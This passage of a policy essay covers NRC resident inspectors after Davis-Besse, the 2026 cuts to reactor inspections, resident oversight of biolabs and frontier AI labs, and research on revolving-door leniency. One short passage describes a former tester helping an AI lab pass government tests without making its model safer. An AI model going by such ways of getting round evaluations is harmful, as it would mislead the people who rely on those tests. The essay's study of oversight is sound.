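It is unclear whether this was capture. Nearly everyone the task force interviewed at the regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and the managers were busy with plants that worried them more. For years, the agency's staff relied on the company's information without checking it, which the NRC's guidance on objectivity, reprinted by GAO, lists as a warning sign. However, an inspector who was too busy, or who did not know how fast the acid could work, would have done the same. Daily contact with the plant cannot be the whole explanation either, because managers at the regional office shared the good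 opinion of it.

Davis-Besse is better evidence of the support resident inspectors need from the rest of their agency. The residents there collected the information the NRC had stationed them to collect. But nobody combined it with what the agency's own researchers knew about corrosion, or told the residents to keep asking until the company had found the leak.

Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations included training inspectors to keep a questioning attitude, checking regularly on how plants control boric acid, and following up on problems that persist without becoming formal violations. The task force also wanted the NRC to measure whether each plant had its full number of resident inspectors.

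### Keeping the posts filled

The NRC had made that harder shortly before the discovery. In January 2000 it decided to move 35 resident posts to the regional offices, where managers could send inspectors to whichever plants needed them. Few of the inspectors moved with the posts, so the offices had to recruit. Regional inspectors also have fewer hours for inspections, so the transfer was equivalent to losing about eight residents (35 × 287 ÷ 1,283). In 2002, when Davis-Besse was also taking up inspectors' time, two of the four regions needed help from elsewhere in the agency to finish their required inspections.

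The staffing measure that followed is the share of days on which a plant has both a qualified resident inspector and a qualified senior resident inspector in post. The NRC looks into any plant that falls below 90%. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*, nine plants fell below that level in 2007 and none did in 2012, when the average was 99.4%.

Turnover also improved. The share of ordinary residents who left their posts or were promoted to senior resident fell from 46% in 2007 to 13% in 2012. The NRC credited this partly to its own efforts and partly to the economy, since fewer people change jobs in a recession. By 2012, residents had been at their current plant for an average of 3.0 years and seniors for 3.6. If arrivals were evenly spread and everyone stayed until the seven-year limit, the average would be 3.5. The limit may therefore have been why many seniors moved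 on by then, though it probably wasn't why ordinary residents did in 1997.

The residents were learning their plants thoroughly, but they had less nuclear experience from outside the NRC than residents had had a few years earlier. The median fell from 10.4 years in 2007 to 4.0 in 2012, and in the north-eastern region at least half the residents had none. The NRC had been hiring more people straight from university. It saw no harm to its inspections. Senior residents still had about ten years of outside experience, though the NRC expected their experience to fall as residents were promoted.

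NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) lists what the agency now tracks in each region: turnover, experience, empty posts, how often a post had to be readvertised because no qualified person applied, and how many residents have exceptions to the seven-year maximum or the four-year minimum. Departing residents can fill in an anonymous survey, and one of the reasons they can tick is that management promotes the industry over adequate safety. Those responses could be an early warning of capture, if people answer honestly. The commissioners receive a staff report on the program every three years, but the spreadsheets behind the figures are not public.

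### The 2026 changes to inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the baseline inspection program since it began in 2000. The agency's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, reports a 38% cut in inspection hours. King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, broke the figure down in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*.

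| Area | Hours per site per year, before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The 38% cut compares the normal number of hours at the start of 2025 with the minimum under the new program, so part of it comes from telling inspectors to aim for the minimum, which the NRC had already done in July 2025. Cuts to security hours make up about 18% of the reduction and come from a separate proposal that the commissioners had not yet approved in March. The total covers only the baseline program, not the extra inspections that a plant receives when it performs badly.

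The final figure may also differ from 38%, because the commissioners changed the plan. King had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year to replace the existing ones, which averaged 280 hours a year. The commissioners wanted it only every three years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo that records their decision. That averages about 58 hours a year and would by itself raise the total cut to around 44%. But the commissioners also kept the regular team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which King had wanted to abolish. This adds back some of the hours, though they cut the team by two people, narrowed the inspection's scope and scheduled it every three years instead of every two.

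Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. Their own inspections take a net 232 fewer hours a year, and they take over some work from regional specialists in engineering, emergency preparedness and security. King expected the added work to fill 100 to 140 of those hours and wanted residents to keep the rest as spare capacity, for example to cover for colleagues at other sites. The commissioners asked for new training to prepare the residents, and also want regional inspectors to learn licensing work as the agency shifts resources toward it.

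The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Emergency reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings of more than very low safety significance has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. The agency was also under political pressure. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress directed it to make inspections more efficient, and in a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

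The first two of these trends are fairly convincing, because a plant cannot easily hide an emergency shutdown and the count does not depend on how hard inspectors look. Findings are weaker evidence. The number of minor findings hit a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. King's staff recognised this and gave minor findings less weight. But even a real improvement does not show that plants would stay as safe with fewer inspections, since the inspections may have helped cause it.

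King's own paper contains some of the best objections. His staff warned that without large teams and deep reviews of a plant's design, inspectors might miss hidden faults, and that the NRC might be slower to notice early signs of decline. They also expected inspectors to share less knowledge with each other. This would affect resident inspectors most, because they would do more specialist work with fewer specialists to ask.

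The official who signed the paper for Region III, the NRC office that had overseen Davis-Besse, also dissented, marking it "non-concur". The NRC has not published the reasons, but the paper mentions a formal disagreement over a different part of the plan, the threshold for recording a finding. Inspectors previously had more room to record a problem because of what it could lead to. Now a problem must generally have some actual effect on the plant's safety, or they treat it as minor. The company still has to correct minor problems, but these generally don't appear as findings in public reports.

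Camacho (2026) reported in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* that staff who spoke anonymously to E&E News before the vote saw the agency's wider reorganisation as bureaucratic and political. They did not expect it to change their daily work much.

Under the new rules, the clogged filters at Davis-Besse would probably still count as a finding, because they disabled leak detectors. A slow leak within the legal limit might not, since the new threshold treats a lost safety margin as minor if the equipment still works. King's plan also cuts the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, on the grounds that plants now handle it well. But more hours would not necessarily have saved the lid in 2000, because the inspectors had already seen the evidence and, under the old rules, recorded no finding about it.

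The NRC plans to finish a review of the new program by December 2028. The commissioners have told staff that they can adjust the inspections again if safety declines significantly. By then, though, some of the regional specialists may have moved to licensing or left, and a replacement hired straight from university would need about two years to qualify.

### Residents in high-containment laboratories

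Like the NRC, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has resident inspectors. The board advises the Energy Department on safety at nuclear weapons sites but cannot license or fine anyone. According to DNFSB's *Resident Inspectors*, the residents often resolve problems by giving informal feedback to the people on site. So residents can be of some use without such powers, provided that the people running the site let them in and listen.

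High-containment laboratories resemble nuclear plants in that the hazard is physical, an inspector can watch the work, and a regulator, here the Federal Select Agent Program, has rules to check the work against and the authority to stop it. A resident inspector could be there when the electricity came back after a failure, instead of reading about it a year later.

The number of laboratories makes this difficult. The program had 181 laboratories with BSL-3 rooms in 2024, and placing two resident inspectors at each would take 362 people, nearly six times the 62 posts it had in 2017. Many of these laboratories are also small, and a full-time inspector might soon have too little left to inspect.

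Residents would make more sense at the eight BSL-4 laboratories, which would need only 16, two at each. A four-person team that visits for three days a year spends about 96 hours on site. Two residents with as much inspection time as the NRC's would spend more than 25 times as long. They would still need engineers and virologists to call on, and they would have only eight sites to rotate between. The cost might be hard to justify unless long observation reveals faults that short visits miss. The program could test this by first placing residents at one or two laboratories.

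### Residents in frontier labs

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on work by the legal scholar Peter Wills, proposes that each company have its own team of supervisors. They would have wide rights to see documents, question staff and attend meetings. People who want strict regulation of AI sometimes imagine government inspectors with desks at the frontier labs, but the essay treats whether the supervisors work in the building as a practical matter.

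The essay compares AI supervision to bank supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and some bank regulators do nearly all of their supervision from their own offices. The essay expects AI supervision to be similar, except when supervisors need to examine the inside of a model. Doing that at the company would be safer than making another copy that someone could steal.

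A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector learns a lot by walking around a nuclear plant, because leaks and rust are visible. An inspector walking around an AI company would probably see mostly people at computers, so access to training records, test results and internal messages would matter much more. Being on site might still help, since an employee with a worry may find it easier to approach an inspector in the corridor than to write to a government office.

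An NRC resident inspector checks a plant against its licence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that frontier AI labs in the United States submit their models for government testing voluntarily. A resident inspector at one of these labs would therefore have no licence to check against and could stay only as long as the company agreed. The European Commission's AI Office would be better placed to try resident inspection because it has legal powers.

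There is also no agreed way to identify and measure the risks of frontier AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), whereas nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor core will be damaged. The LessWrong essay takes this lack of agreement as a reason to prefer supervisors with discretion over fixed rules, which would soon be out of date. But an inspector with a lot of discretion and no agreed standard may adopt the company's view of what is safe. Even at Davis-Besse, where the NRC had a legal limit for leaks and detailed procedures, its inspectors accepted the company's explanations.

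The number of companies is more manageable. The essay counts three to six US companies at the frontier, and the Carnegie Endowment counts five to ten. Putting a team of 15 to 20 inspectors at each of six companies would take 90 to 120 people, about as many as AISI's entire technical staff and far more than CAISI could afford on its current budget.

Rotating inspectors is awkward with so few companies, however. The NRC can move a resident to any of about 50 other plants, and the plants' owners mostly have little to fear from what the inspector already knows. An inspector who moved from one frontier lab to another would take the first lab's most valuable secrets to a direct competitor, so labs might show their residents less.

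The calculation of how long an inspector should stay at one site would also change. It relies on the plant staying much the same once the inspector has learned it, as a reactor does for decades. If a frontier lab replaced its models and methods every year, an inspector who took a year to learn them would never catch up, and a longer tour would not help. Some knowledge would last longer, such as who makes the decisions and how the company behaves when a test goes badly. An inspector would need several years to learn this, and in that time could also become friends with the company's staff.

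## Whether the revolving door makes regulators lenient

An inspector who makes friends at a company may also hope to work there. Economists have studied whether such hopes change how officials behave before they leave. Most of the evidence comes from patents and finance, where researchers can match individual decisions, or at least those of whole agencies, to officials' later careers.

### Three predictions

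Under the quid pro quo view, officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a well-paid job after government an "implicit bribe", which a company can offer where open bribes are too risky. Nobody has to discuss a deal, because an official who sees a lenient colleague move to a better-paid job can infer that leniency may be rewarded.

Under the schooling view, companies hire former officials for their expertise. An official who wants such a job has a reason to learn the field thoroughly and to show what she knows. Winning difficult cases is a good way to do that, so the hope of a job could make her stricter.

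Officials might also favour complicated rules, because companies will pay for someone who understands them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) discusses this possibility for bank regulators and calls it "regulatory schooling", a phrase that other researchers use for expertise. The revolving door could then do harm without making regulators lenient, by burdening companies with needlessly complex rules.

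### A simple model

Suppose an official chooses her strictness, s, to maximise

u(s) + p(s)W,

where u is her satisfaction in her present job, p is the chance of an offer from industry, and W is how much more the new job is worth to her than staying.

With no offer in prospect, she chooses the strictness she thinks right, where u′(s) = 0. Otherwise she chooses the point where u′(s) = −p′(s)W. She is more lenient than she thinks right if strictness deters employers (p′(s) < 0), and stricter if it impresses them (p′(s) > 0). The quid pro quo and schooling views therefore differ on the sign of p′(s). The complexity view is about which rules she writes, so this model does not cover it.

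For example, suppose strictness, s, runs from 0 to 10 and the official thinks 6 is right. Choosing s reduces her satisfaction by the equivalent of $1,000 × (s − 6)².

| Effect of one more point of strictness on the chance of an offer | Value of the job | Strictness she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 6 |
| 2 percentage points lower | $200,000 | 4 |
| 2 percentage points higher | $200,000 | 8 |
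| 2 percentage points lower | $100,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 percentage points lower | $2 million | 5 |

In the second row, dropping from 6 to 4 costs her $4,000 in satisfaction but makes an offer 4 percentage points more likely, which is worth $8,000. Dropping to 3 would cost her another $5,000 and gain her only $4,000 more, so she stops at 4.

The last row is the most relevant to AI. When a future job is worth millions, even a faint belief that strictness puts employers off can change an official's behaviour. How far it changes also depends on how much she cares about doing her current job properly. If she minded departing from 6 twice as much, she would move only half as far.

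Che (1995) modeled the revolving door formally in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*. Che showed that letting officials move to industry can make them more effective, because the skills that industry wants may also help them regulate, and more aggressive, because they want to signal those skills. Even collusion can benefit the government, because an official who hopes to sell her silence has to monitor the company harder to find something it wants hidden, and the deal may then fall through.

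Che's result shows a weakness in the simple model, which treats strictness as one thing. An official decides both how hard to look for faults and what to do about any she finds, and an employer may want her to be strict about one and lenient about the other.

### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

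In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. In the paper's 2024 revision, examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The average grant rate was 63%.

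The lowest of these estimates allows for some examiners being more generous and some firms filing better applications. Examiners also had little chance to pick a favoured firm's strongest applications, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each narrow speciality.

Three results make it less likely that examiners granted a firm more patents, and later joined it, simply because they admired its work. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer, by 4.2 to 7.5 percentage points, as one would expect if they were looking for work in that area. The effect was weaker in years when firms hired few examiners, such as during recessions. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed were not.

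The leniency seems to have let weaker patents through. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents.

The study cannot show whether anyone made a deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. It also cannot show that the patent office would do better if examiners could not leave for law firms. The prospect of a law-firm job may attract better examiners or make them work harder, and comparing one examiner's decisions about different firms would miss both benefits.

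A law firm may still want to hire an examiner who let weak applications through, because examiners can show their skill while granting a patent. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare such an examiner to an academic referee who describes a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then dismisses them.

### Government lawyers

A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them had left for private law firms by 2011, when data collection ended.

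The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages than their colleagues in cases with damages, and were no different from them on the other two measures.

The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Where the firm was at the 75th percentile for this specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. This fits the schooling view, because a specialist firm has the most use for someone who knows how the SEC wins its cases.

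On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were more lenient if they had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Perhaps those firms were paying more for connections than for skill.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only what happens after the SEC decides to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have helped to get a case dropped before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates but never charges. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been harder to drop. If lawyers had been letting companies off early, they might have been unable to do so in these prominent cases and been lenient after the SEC sued instead. Outcomes did not differ with media attention, which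 is mildly reassuring.

The best lawyers might also win more for the government and receive more job offers, even if the hope of an offer never changed anyone's behaviour. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience. They also argue that if ability explained the whole result, able lawyers who left for other employers should have been tougher too. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a specialist firm is probably the best judge of who is good at SEC cases.

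Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

### Bank examiners

Many US banks alternate between federal and state examiners, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law sets the rotation, so neither agency can choose to visit when a bank is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same banks. The sample ran from 1996 to 2010 and covered state banks with assets under $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

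Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, which suggests that state examiners were too lenient rather than federal examiners too harsh.

To find out whether job prospects were responsible, Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to estimate the share of each state's examiners who later moved into private finance. The share was lower in the lenient states, but it should have been higher if examiners were trading leniency for jobs.

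This test is much weaker than the comparison of ratings. The rotation ensures that federal and state examiners see the same banks, but states with high and low turnover may differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues also use the same turnover figure to measure examiners' quality, reasoning that banks hire the better ones. A state with able examiners would then catch more faults and lose more staff to banks, even if the hope of a job made each examiner slightly more lenient. The result is evidence that job offers do not explain why some states are more lenient than others, but the prospect of an offer may still influence an individual examiner.

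Other factors better explained the gap between state and federal examiners. The gap was about 50% wider when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, probably because state officials were reluctant to endanger local jobs. It was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and in states where more examiners had at least five years' experience.

A lack of expertise can look like regulatory capture. An examiner who does not understand a bank's loans may give it the same good rating as one who hopes to work there. When APHIS sent its security specialist to inspect ventilation, any fault he missed could also have looked like leniency. An agency that suspects its inspectors of going easy on laboratories should check whether they were qualified to spot the problems they missed.

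Lucca and colleagues studied about 34,000 careers in bank regulation, also using online CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was strict, the reverse of what the quid pro quo view predicts. However, banks under pressure from regulators need people who understand regulation, whether or not those people were strict themselves. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat naive and could miss distortions at a finer level.

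### What companies gain

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined what happened to US financial firms after they hired former officials, using data from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size. Hiring executives without regulatory experience, or officials from an agency that did not regulate the firm, did not have the same effect.

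Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators to help them manage risk, perhaps at the regulator's request. They found little sign that firms received fewer penalties or smaller fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they say only that any trading of favours "is not flagrant". If a firm becomes safer after hiring an official, that is also weak evidence of how she treated it in government, because a lenient regulator might still be good at managing risk.

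Firms can also use former officials' knowledge against the government. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the careers of 420,153 people in senior corporate jobs. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency rose by 74–87%. The firm was also more than twice as likely to renegotiate its contracts, and it obtained 24% larger price increases.

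Emery and Faccio attribute the extra contracts mainly to what the former officials knew, not to favours they had done the firm beforehand. They found that firms were also more likely to win a contract in the year before they appointed a former official, but a firm might have hired the official to help carry out that contract.

A tester who leaves an agency that tests AI models for a job at a frontier lab would know which attacks the agency tries and which it leaves out. She could help the lab pass the tests without making its model safer, even if she had been the agency's strictest tester.

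### Counting moves

Bien and Prasad (2016) studied medical reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration, whose work is closer to overseeing research hazards than a bank examiner's is. According to Emery and Faccio, 15 of the 55 who reviewed cancer drugs between 2001 and 2010 (27%) later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This figure does not show whether those 15 had been more lenient than the other 40, and a comparison of so few reviewers could detect only a large difference.

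The same limitation applies to Eckstein, Granov and Shillo's *Leave the Door Open?*, a 2026 law article. It argues that the revolving door's effects depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the kind of job she moves to, so a single set of rules is a mistake. Eckstein and colleagues collected the career histories of 6,430 directors and executives at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

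According to their summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 495 of these people had worked in government. Of those, 83 came from the military and 65 from the Federal Reserve, but only 13 came from the SEC, and few or none from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration. Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector where they had worked as officials.

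These figures show that moves to the top of large companies are much more common from some agencies than from others, but they do not measure leniency. The article relies on earlier research for its evidence on leniency, including the patent study. The article's conclusion is plausible, but the earlier studies differed in their methods as well as in the agencies they covered, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from the agencies themselves. The figures also leave out officials who took ordinary technical jobs, which laboratory inspectors and model testers would be more likely to take.

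### Do officials prefer complicated rules?

Fewer studies have tested the complexity view. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) studied the heads of 50 US agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who had worked in the private sector both before and after the job enforced rules more strictly than the others and oversaw more complex rules. Their summary gives two different sample sizes, about 500 regulators and 1,338.

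This fits both the complexity view and the schooling view, but a simpler possibility is that presidents choose people with private-sector experience to run agencies whose rules are already complicated or becoming more so.

Emery and Faccio cite a study that points the other way, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), which found that agency employees who later moved to the private sector issued fewer rules than those who stayed, and that their rules cost less to comply with. The findings may differ because agency heads gain from a reputation for activity, while their staff gain from a reputation for being reasonable. The evidence does not yet settle whether the revolving door makes rules more complicated.

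### Arriving from industry

Most of this research concerns officials who leave for industry. There is less evidence on whether officials who come from industry are lenient, which an agency that hires practitioners also needs to know.

deHaan and colleagues checked 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case and found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is encouraging, but a sample that small could miss a modest effect.

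Research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, is older and harder to interpret. Gormley (1979) found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry. Cohen (1986) studied the commissioners again, and later researchers disagree about what he found. Emery and Faccio cite him as finding that an industry background was unimportant, while deHaan and colleagues cite him in support of Gormley. They also report the objection that a commissioner's background is hard to separate from party politics.

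Barbosa and Straub (2017) studied health purchasing in Brazil. According to the summary in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021), civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought at lower prices, while those who had come from a supplier bought more from their old employer and paid more.

In the Brazilian case, the problem came from new recruits rather than from staff who left. Buying medicines is different from inspecting a laboratory, but the result is a reason for an agency to keep new recruits away from their former employers' cases at least as carefully as it watches staff who are about to leave.

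The US Agriculture Department's oversight of biotechnology firms is closer to research hazards. Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door*, a dissertation that covers this case, argues that agencies take an active part in the exchange of staff rather than just losing staff to companies. AISI did this when it recruited from frontier labs.

Hiring from one background can also lead to cultural capture. The SEC's enforcement division may be an example. According to an article in ProMarket, none of its middle or senior managers in January 2020 had worked for the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. This doesn't show whether their absence changed any decision. An AI testing body could check how many of its own managers had worked for organisations critical of the frontier labs.

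### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured how examiners treated the particular firms that later hired them, whereas deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough lawyers were on defendants in general. An official can be strict with almost everyone and still favour one company.

The revolving door can make an official stricter on average but more lenient toward a future employer. For example, an official who oversees 20 companies might think a strictness of 6 is right, but apply 8 to 19 of them to build a reputation and 4 to the one she hopes to join. Her average would be 7.8, so a study of averages would correctly find that the revolving door had made her stricter, but would miss her leniency toward the company she hopes to join.

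According to Emery and Faccio, Kempf (2020) studied 245 credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's and found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate ones, but that leniency towards a particular bank also improved an analyst's chance of a job there. DeHaan and colleagues describe another study of rating analysts, which found that those who left to join a company they had rated tended to be tough until their last year. An average over their whole time in the job would hide that change.

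The studies also look at different stages of a decision. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see patent examiners' final decisions, both grants and rejections, while deHaan and colleagues could see only the cases that the SEC chose to bring.

Nearly all of these studies are also limited because researchers can see which officials got jobs in industry but not which ones hoped to. An official who was lenient for years in the hope of an offer but never received one counts among those who stayed. This makes the stayers look more lenient and could hide an effect of the revolving door. Tabakovic and Wollmann partly avoid the problem by looking at other firms near the eventual employer, but it usually remains when researchers compare leavers with stayers.

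Overall, the evidence is against the idea that officials who plan to leave are generally lenient, but it does much less to rule out favours to particular employers. Of the main studies, only the patent study tested for such favours directly, decision by decision, and it found them.

### Few employers

Pathogen and AI oversight differ from patents and finance in ways that could make the revolving door more dangerous or less so.

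A company cannot sign a contract promising an official a job in return for leniency, so the official has to trust it. De Chiara and Schwarz show that the promise can be credible if the company deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about the future. A company that needs the agency only once has no reason to keep its word, so the official has no reason to trust it. Because hiring is public, each official can see how the company treated the last one. Bribes have to stay secret, so a company cannot build a reputation with them in the same way.

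In the basic model, each official makes only one report, but the company continues to operate. Even an official who makes few decisions can therefore be open to influence, as long as the company will need the agency again. Frontier labs fit this description well because they release one AI model after another and people notice whom they hire. A university laboratory fits it less well because it may see inspectors only every year or two and seldom have a suitable vacancy.

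The financial incentive differs too. Many of the laboratories that hold select agents belong to universities or governments, where scientists probably earn about as much as inspectors. That would make W small in the model, and with it the temptation to be lenient. W is much larger for AISI's staff, but many of them have already given up industry pay once, which suggests that u is steeper too.

There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a tester who wants to work in the industry could reasonably expect an offer from any of them. Patent examiners showed other firms nearby at least half the leniency they showed their future employers. If AI testers behaved the same way, taking a tester off one lab's tests would not remove the conflict, because she might be just as careful not to offend the others. It would help if testers had good prospects outside the labs, for example at Irving's non-profit,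 Resolution, which might well prefer to hire someone with a reputation for being strict.

### Rare decisions

Tabakovic and Wollmann analyzed about a million decisions. An agency that oversees hazardous research makes far fewer, so it might be unable to detect the same amount of leniency.

Suppose laboratories normally pass 63% of inspections, the same as the average grant rate for patents, but pass 73% when the inspector later comes to work for them. A researcher would need about 340 inspections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. If one inspection in 20 involved an inspector's future employer, collecting 340 of them would take about 35 years.

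CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, using different tests on different models. With so few comparable cases, an agency would probably find no statistical evidence of leniency even if its officials were lenient, so reporting that it found none can't reassure anyone. It would learn more by having a second expert review a few decisions in detail, starting with those that concerned an official's next employer.

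### Hidden errors

The patent and banking studies could also check officials' decisions against later events. Weak patents attracted fewer citations, and some leniently rated banks failed. But a laboratory with faulty ventilation may run for years without an accident, so nobody may ever discover that an inspector should have stopped its work.

This makes leniency safer for the official. NECSI, a research institute that studies complex systems, describes a model of collusion between companies and regulators. Bar-Yam, a researcher there, comments that integrity is hard to maintain when the rewards are large and the harm is severe but not obvious. He was talking about finance, but his comment applies at least as well to research hazards.

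Hidden errors also weaken the incentive to be strict. Under the schooling view, officials work hard because prospective employers can see the results, as they can when an SEC lawyer wins large damages. Employers have more trouble telling a careful laboratory inspector from a careless one if no laboratory that either inspected has had an accident.

AI testing is different in this respect because AISI shares its findings with the developers, so the labs can see how good the testers are, often better than the public can. A lab has good reason to hire someone who finds serious faults in its models, but less reason to welcome an alarming public report about them.

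A tester who wanted a job at a lab might then do best by searching hard, telling the lab everything and describing the results mildly in public. In the model's terms, p′(s) would be positive for finding faults and negative for publicising them. This is a prediction from the incentives, and these studies do not show that AISI's or CAISI's testers behave this way. Counting the faults testers find would not reveal such behaviour. Someone with access to both their private and public reports would have to compare the two.

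## Rules that limit capture, and what they cost

An agency that is unlikely to detect leniency can still make it less tempting or harder to carry out. The US has tried to restrict moves between government and industry by law since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Some rules apply when an employee joins, some while she works there, and some after she leaves.

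### Refusing to hire insiders

The strictest entry rule, hiring nobody from the industry, would keep out people who favour their old employers but also most of the expertise. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) found that about 69% of the people who headed 50 US agencies had previously worked in the private sector.

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) uses a formal model to show that a ban could even increase the industry's influence. In the model, a government can write a policy itself or accept one from an interest group. Both want the policy to work well, but they disagree about its aims. A government without expertise will accept a well-made policy that favors the group's aims, because its own would be worse. Once an insider joins, the government can write a better policy itself, so the group has to concede more.

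For example, suppose an industry drafts a standard for testing ventilation, and its technical quality is worth 9 points to the agency. The agency loses x² points if the standard is x steps too lenient. If the agency's own attempt would be worth nothing, it will accept a draft up to three steps too lenient, since 9 − 3² = 0. If it hires an engineer and can write a standard worth 5 points, it will accept at most two steps, since 9 − 2² = 5. (The full model also lets the industry vary the quality of its draft.)

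To isolate the effect of expertise, Hübert and colleagues assume that the insider cannot change the government's aims. They make no claim about how common bias is. An engineer who persuaded her new colleagues that three steps of leniency was sensible would cancel the gain from hiring her. The model therefore supports hiring insiders to draft and test, but someone else should decide how strict the agency should be.

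### Declaring and selling interests

A recruit can declare her shares, other jobs and family ties to the industry. Managers then know which cases to keep from her, though any conflict of interest remains. Her declaration won't cover the company she hopes to join next unless the agency requires staff to report job talks as soon as they begin.

Selling shares removes an official's financial interest completely, but stepping aside from one company's cases doesn't, because a shareholder in one frontier lab may also gain when the agency is hard on a competitor.

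AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, may have given up a lot of money by selling his stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the later one, or less if Anthropic issued new shares in between. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth said. He called the choice expensive but right.

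The sale ended his financial interest in Anthropic, but selling a stake cannot remove goodwill towards a company someone backed early. Requiring every recruit to sell would also cost early employees of successful labs the most, and they may know the most about how those labs work.

### Stepping aside

Recusal means standing aside from decisions in which one has a conflict of interest. It stops an employee from deciding her former employer's case, but she can still talk to the colleague who does. Recusal also removes the person who knows the company best. An agency could recover some of that knowledge by letting her answer factual questions in writing, so that there is a record of what she told her colleagues.

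Recusal is harder for someone in charge. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to take a job at Anthropic. The science minister later told Parliament in a letter that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and, in August, agreed conditions that would let Clifford do both jobs (McDonald, 2026). He would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA's information would be kept from the company.

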